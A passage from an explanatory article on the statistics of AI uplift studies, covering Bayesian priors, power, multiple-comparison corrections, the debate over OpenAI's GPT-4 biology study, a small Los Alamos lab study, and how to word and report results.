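A sceptic who expects an uplift near zero might choose as a prior a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 0.10 log units. An optimist who has read about large effects elsewhere might centre the curve on 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.15. The analysis averages the centre of the prior and the study's estimate, weighting each by one divided by its variance. The sceptic's prior has a weight of 1/0.10² = 100, and the study's estimate of 0.15 has a weight of 1/0.153², or about 43. The sceptic's updated estimate is therefore (100 × 0 + 43 × 0.15)/143, or about 0.04.

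| | Sceptic | Optimist |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the uplift is positive, before the study | 50% | 91% |
| The same after a result of 0.15 with 12 people per arm | 70% | 95% |
| Best estimate with 12 people per arm | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| Chance after a result of 0.15 with 100 people per arm | over 99% | over 99% |
| Best estimate with 100 people per arm | 0.12 | 0.16 |

If an optimist reports only "a 95% probability that the model helps", readers can't see that the optimist's probability was already 91% before the study began. The laboratory study's 85.5% probability of some benefit also depends on a prior, but less strongly because the analysis used more data.

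Priors can also counteract exaggeration. If the invented study found an uplift of 0.33, just large enough to be significant, the sceptic would reduce it to about 0.10. Past trials can supply such a prior. *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (2020) estimates that the median trial has 13% power, and at that power significant results are on average 2.9 times too large. Anyone who prefers a more optimistic prior for language models should explain why uplift studies differ from earlier trials.

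### The dispute over OpenAI's biology study

In 2024, people disagreed about what one small study showed. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes an experiment with 50 biology experts and 50 students. All participants had the internet, and half of each group also had GPT-4. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 provided "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy, and that the uplift was too small to be conclusive.

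With 25 people in each of the four cells, a comparison within one group has 80% power only for effects of about 0.8 standard deviations. OpenAI also corrected for multiple comparisons. The usual Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, so with ten tests each p-value must be below 0.005 instead of 0.05. This makes false positives less likely but real effects even harder to detect.

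In *When looked at carefully*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that the correction was inappropriate. He wrote that it guards against searching many unrelated outcomes for a lucky result, whereas this study had one obvious question, whether the model makes people more accurate. He thought a single test of overall accuracy would have been significant. He also pointed out that nine of ten comparisons favoured the model, and that on one task four of 25 experts succeeded with GPT-4, compared with one of 25 without it.

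Marcus was right that a single question needs a single test, and OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by naming total accuracy as the primary outcome in advance, which is more convincing than choosing it after seeing the results. The other evidence is also weaker than it looks. The same people did all the tasks, so one group of unusually able participants could tilt five comparisons at once. If the model had no effect, nine or more of ten comparisons would point the same way only about 2% of the time, but that figure assumes the comparisons are independent. Four successes against one gives a p-value of about 0.35 even without any correction.

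Others overstated the result in the opposite direction. A summary on the forum LessWrong was titled *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs*, although OpenAI had found a small positive effect that it couldn't distinguish from zero. This difference matters to anyone worried about misuse, because a study of this size could easily miss a moderate uplift.

Later studies have been larger. The laboratory study had 153 participants, and Gupta and colleagues analysed plans from 527. They also set their criteria in advance. Uplift counted as material only if at least one measure improved by 10% of its scale and the improvement was significant after a Bonferroni correction. This had to hold both when people planned from scratch with the model and when they used it to revise an existing plan. Only the radiological plans met these criteria. After Amazon added safeguards, the model no longer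 exceeded the thresholds on a retest.

Dividing 527 people among four kinds of weapon and three groups leaves about 45 in each group for each kind. For each kind, comparing the roughly 45 who started with the model to the roughly 90 who started without it gives an interval of about 0.36 standard deviations on either side. Failing to meet the criteria for the other three kinds of weapon therefore doesn't show that uplift was below 10% of the scale, because the whole interval would have to lie below 10% to show that.

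### Ten people at Los Alamos

Some researchers doubt that uplift studies should test hypotheses at all. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory with no laboratory experience tried to get harmless bacteria to produce a protein. All ten had the internet, and five also had OpenAI's o1 model. On the first attempt, three people with the model and one without it completed all three days of work. After a second attempt, the totals were four with the model and three without it.

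Romero-Severson and colleagues describe the result as consistent with uplift, but it is also consistent with no uplift. A randomisation test on the first attempts gives a p-value of 0.52. The difference was 40 percentage points in favour of the model arm, but a 95% interval calculated with Newcombe's method, which suits small samples, runs from 16 points in favour of the internet arm to 73 points in favour of the model arm. An expert helped participants who were stuck, which may have narrowed the gap.

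They argue that formal hypothesis testing "does not make sense for uplift studies", because people vary too much in aptitude and motivation and the outcomes are too hard to measure. They recommend recording in detail where people make mistakes and how they use the model. In an earlier version of the study, this revealed a problem that a developer can act on and that a p-value would not have shown. Volunteers used a ChatGPT model that could see and speak, and it often told them to press a red button on equipment that had none.

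Variation between people is a reason to estimate uncertainty. If motivation varies widely, the result depends more on who happened to be in each arm, and an interval shows how much. Researchers can publish a difference with its interval without labeling the result significant or non-significant. If they leave out the interval, readers who see three successes in one arm and one in the other will draw their own conclusion. Descriptions of novices' mistakes also need a comparison arm, because novices without a model make mistakes too, and only the difference is due to access.

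Romero-Severson and colleagues do want larger studies. They suggest making the model arm about as large as one divided by the chance that a would-be attacker gives up after a failure. If that chance is 1%, the arm should have about 100 people, to catch successes that occur 1% of the time. But 100 people give only a 63% chance of seeing at least one such success, and a 95% chance requires about 300. The rule also doesn't give a size for the comparison arm. The organisers of the invented study should follow Romero-Severson and colleagues' advice about observation and still calculate the interval.

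### A narrow interval around a biased answer

Recruiting more participants reduces only the error that comes from chance. It can't correct an error in the reference answer, which is the same for every participant.

In the earlier example with validation tasks, a gain in closeness to the experts of 0.05 in squared log units corresponded to a gain in accuracy of only 0.02. Suppose a study with twelve people per arm estimates the gain in closeness at 0.05, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.15. That interval includes the true gain in accuracy, 0.02. With 1,200 people per arm, the interval narrows to between 0.04 and 0.06 and no longer includes 0.02. The larger study measures closeness more precisely, but a reader who takes its result for a gain in accuracy will overestimate that gain with more confidence.

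The usual interval also treats the panel's answer as exact. The organisers can check how much the result depends on the choice of experts by recalculating the uplift five times, leaving out a different expert each time, and publishing the range. A wide range suggests the result may depend on one expert, though the experts could still share an error if the range is narrow.

### Wording the result

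The first two results below could come from the invented study, and the third from a version with 400 people per arm.

| Uplift in log units (95% interval) | Wording that goes too far | Wording the data support |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (−0.27 to 0.37) | The model does not help novices. | The study is too small to show whether access helps, and a large benefit or harm remains possible. |
| 0.40 (0.08 to 0.72) | The model brings novices to expert level. | Access probably brought novices closer to the experts, but 0.40 is likely to be too high. |
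| 0.06 (0.01 to 0.11) | The model greatly improves novices' estimates. | Access brought novices slightly closer to the experts, and a gain above 0.11 is unlikely. |

Before claiming that a model makes no important difference, researchers have to decide how large a difference would be important. If they consider 0.10 log units the smallest important uplift, the whole interval must lie between −0.10 and 0.10. That takes more than 100 people per arm, even if the estimate is exactly zero.

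For the invented study, a claim that follows the template in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* would read roughly as follows: "Among novices evaluating four public programmes for 90 minutes each, assignment to a language model changed the distance between their estimates and those of five experts by an estimated −0.15 log units (95% interval −0.47 to 0.17), compared with web search without AI summaries." A negative change is an improvement, because it means the novices' estimates were closer to the experts'. The template also includes a statement that conclusions about other people, tasks or models need more evidence.

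### What to register and report

The organisers' dated plan should give the primary measure, the rule for combining experts' answers, the unit of randomisation, the number of participants, when recruitment stops, the exact analysis and any priors. Under the same guidelines, researchers should also name the smallest effect that would matter in practice and mark every analysis they add later as exploratory. This is particularly important in a study of 24 people, where dropping one participant with inconvenient results can change the conclusion.

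After the study, the organisers should report how many people they screened, assigned and analysed in each arm, and why anyone left. The guidelines also call for effects in raw and standardised units, exact p-values and, if researchers assigned whole groups to arms, the intraclass correlation. Others can combine several small studies into a more precise estimate only if each study's report gives the average, standard deviation and number of participants for each arm. With 24 participants, the organisers could publish every anonymised score.

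*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, to make developers' model cards more informative. It mainly covers automated tests, with preliminary guidance on uplift studies in an appendix. Developers following it would, among other things, give measures of uncertainty, state what results would have changed their conclusion and whether they registered this in advance, and describe notable disagreements over what the results mean. In the invented study, the organisers could write in advance that they will call the model helpful only if the interval excludes zero, and unhelpful only if it excludes an uplift of 0.10. With twelve people per arm, the most likely outcome is that they can draw neither conclusion.
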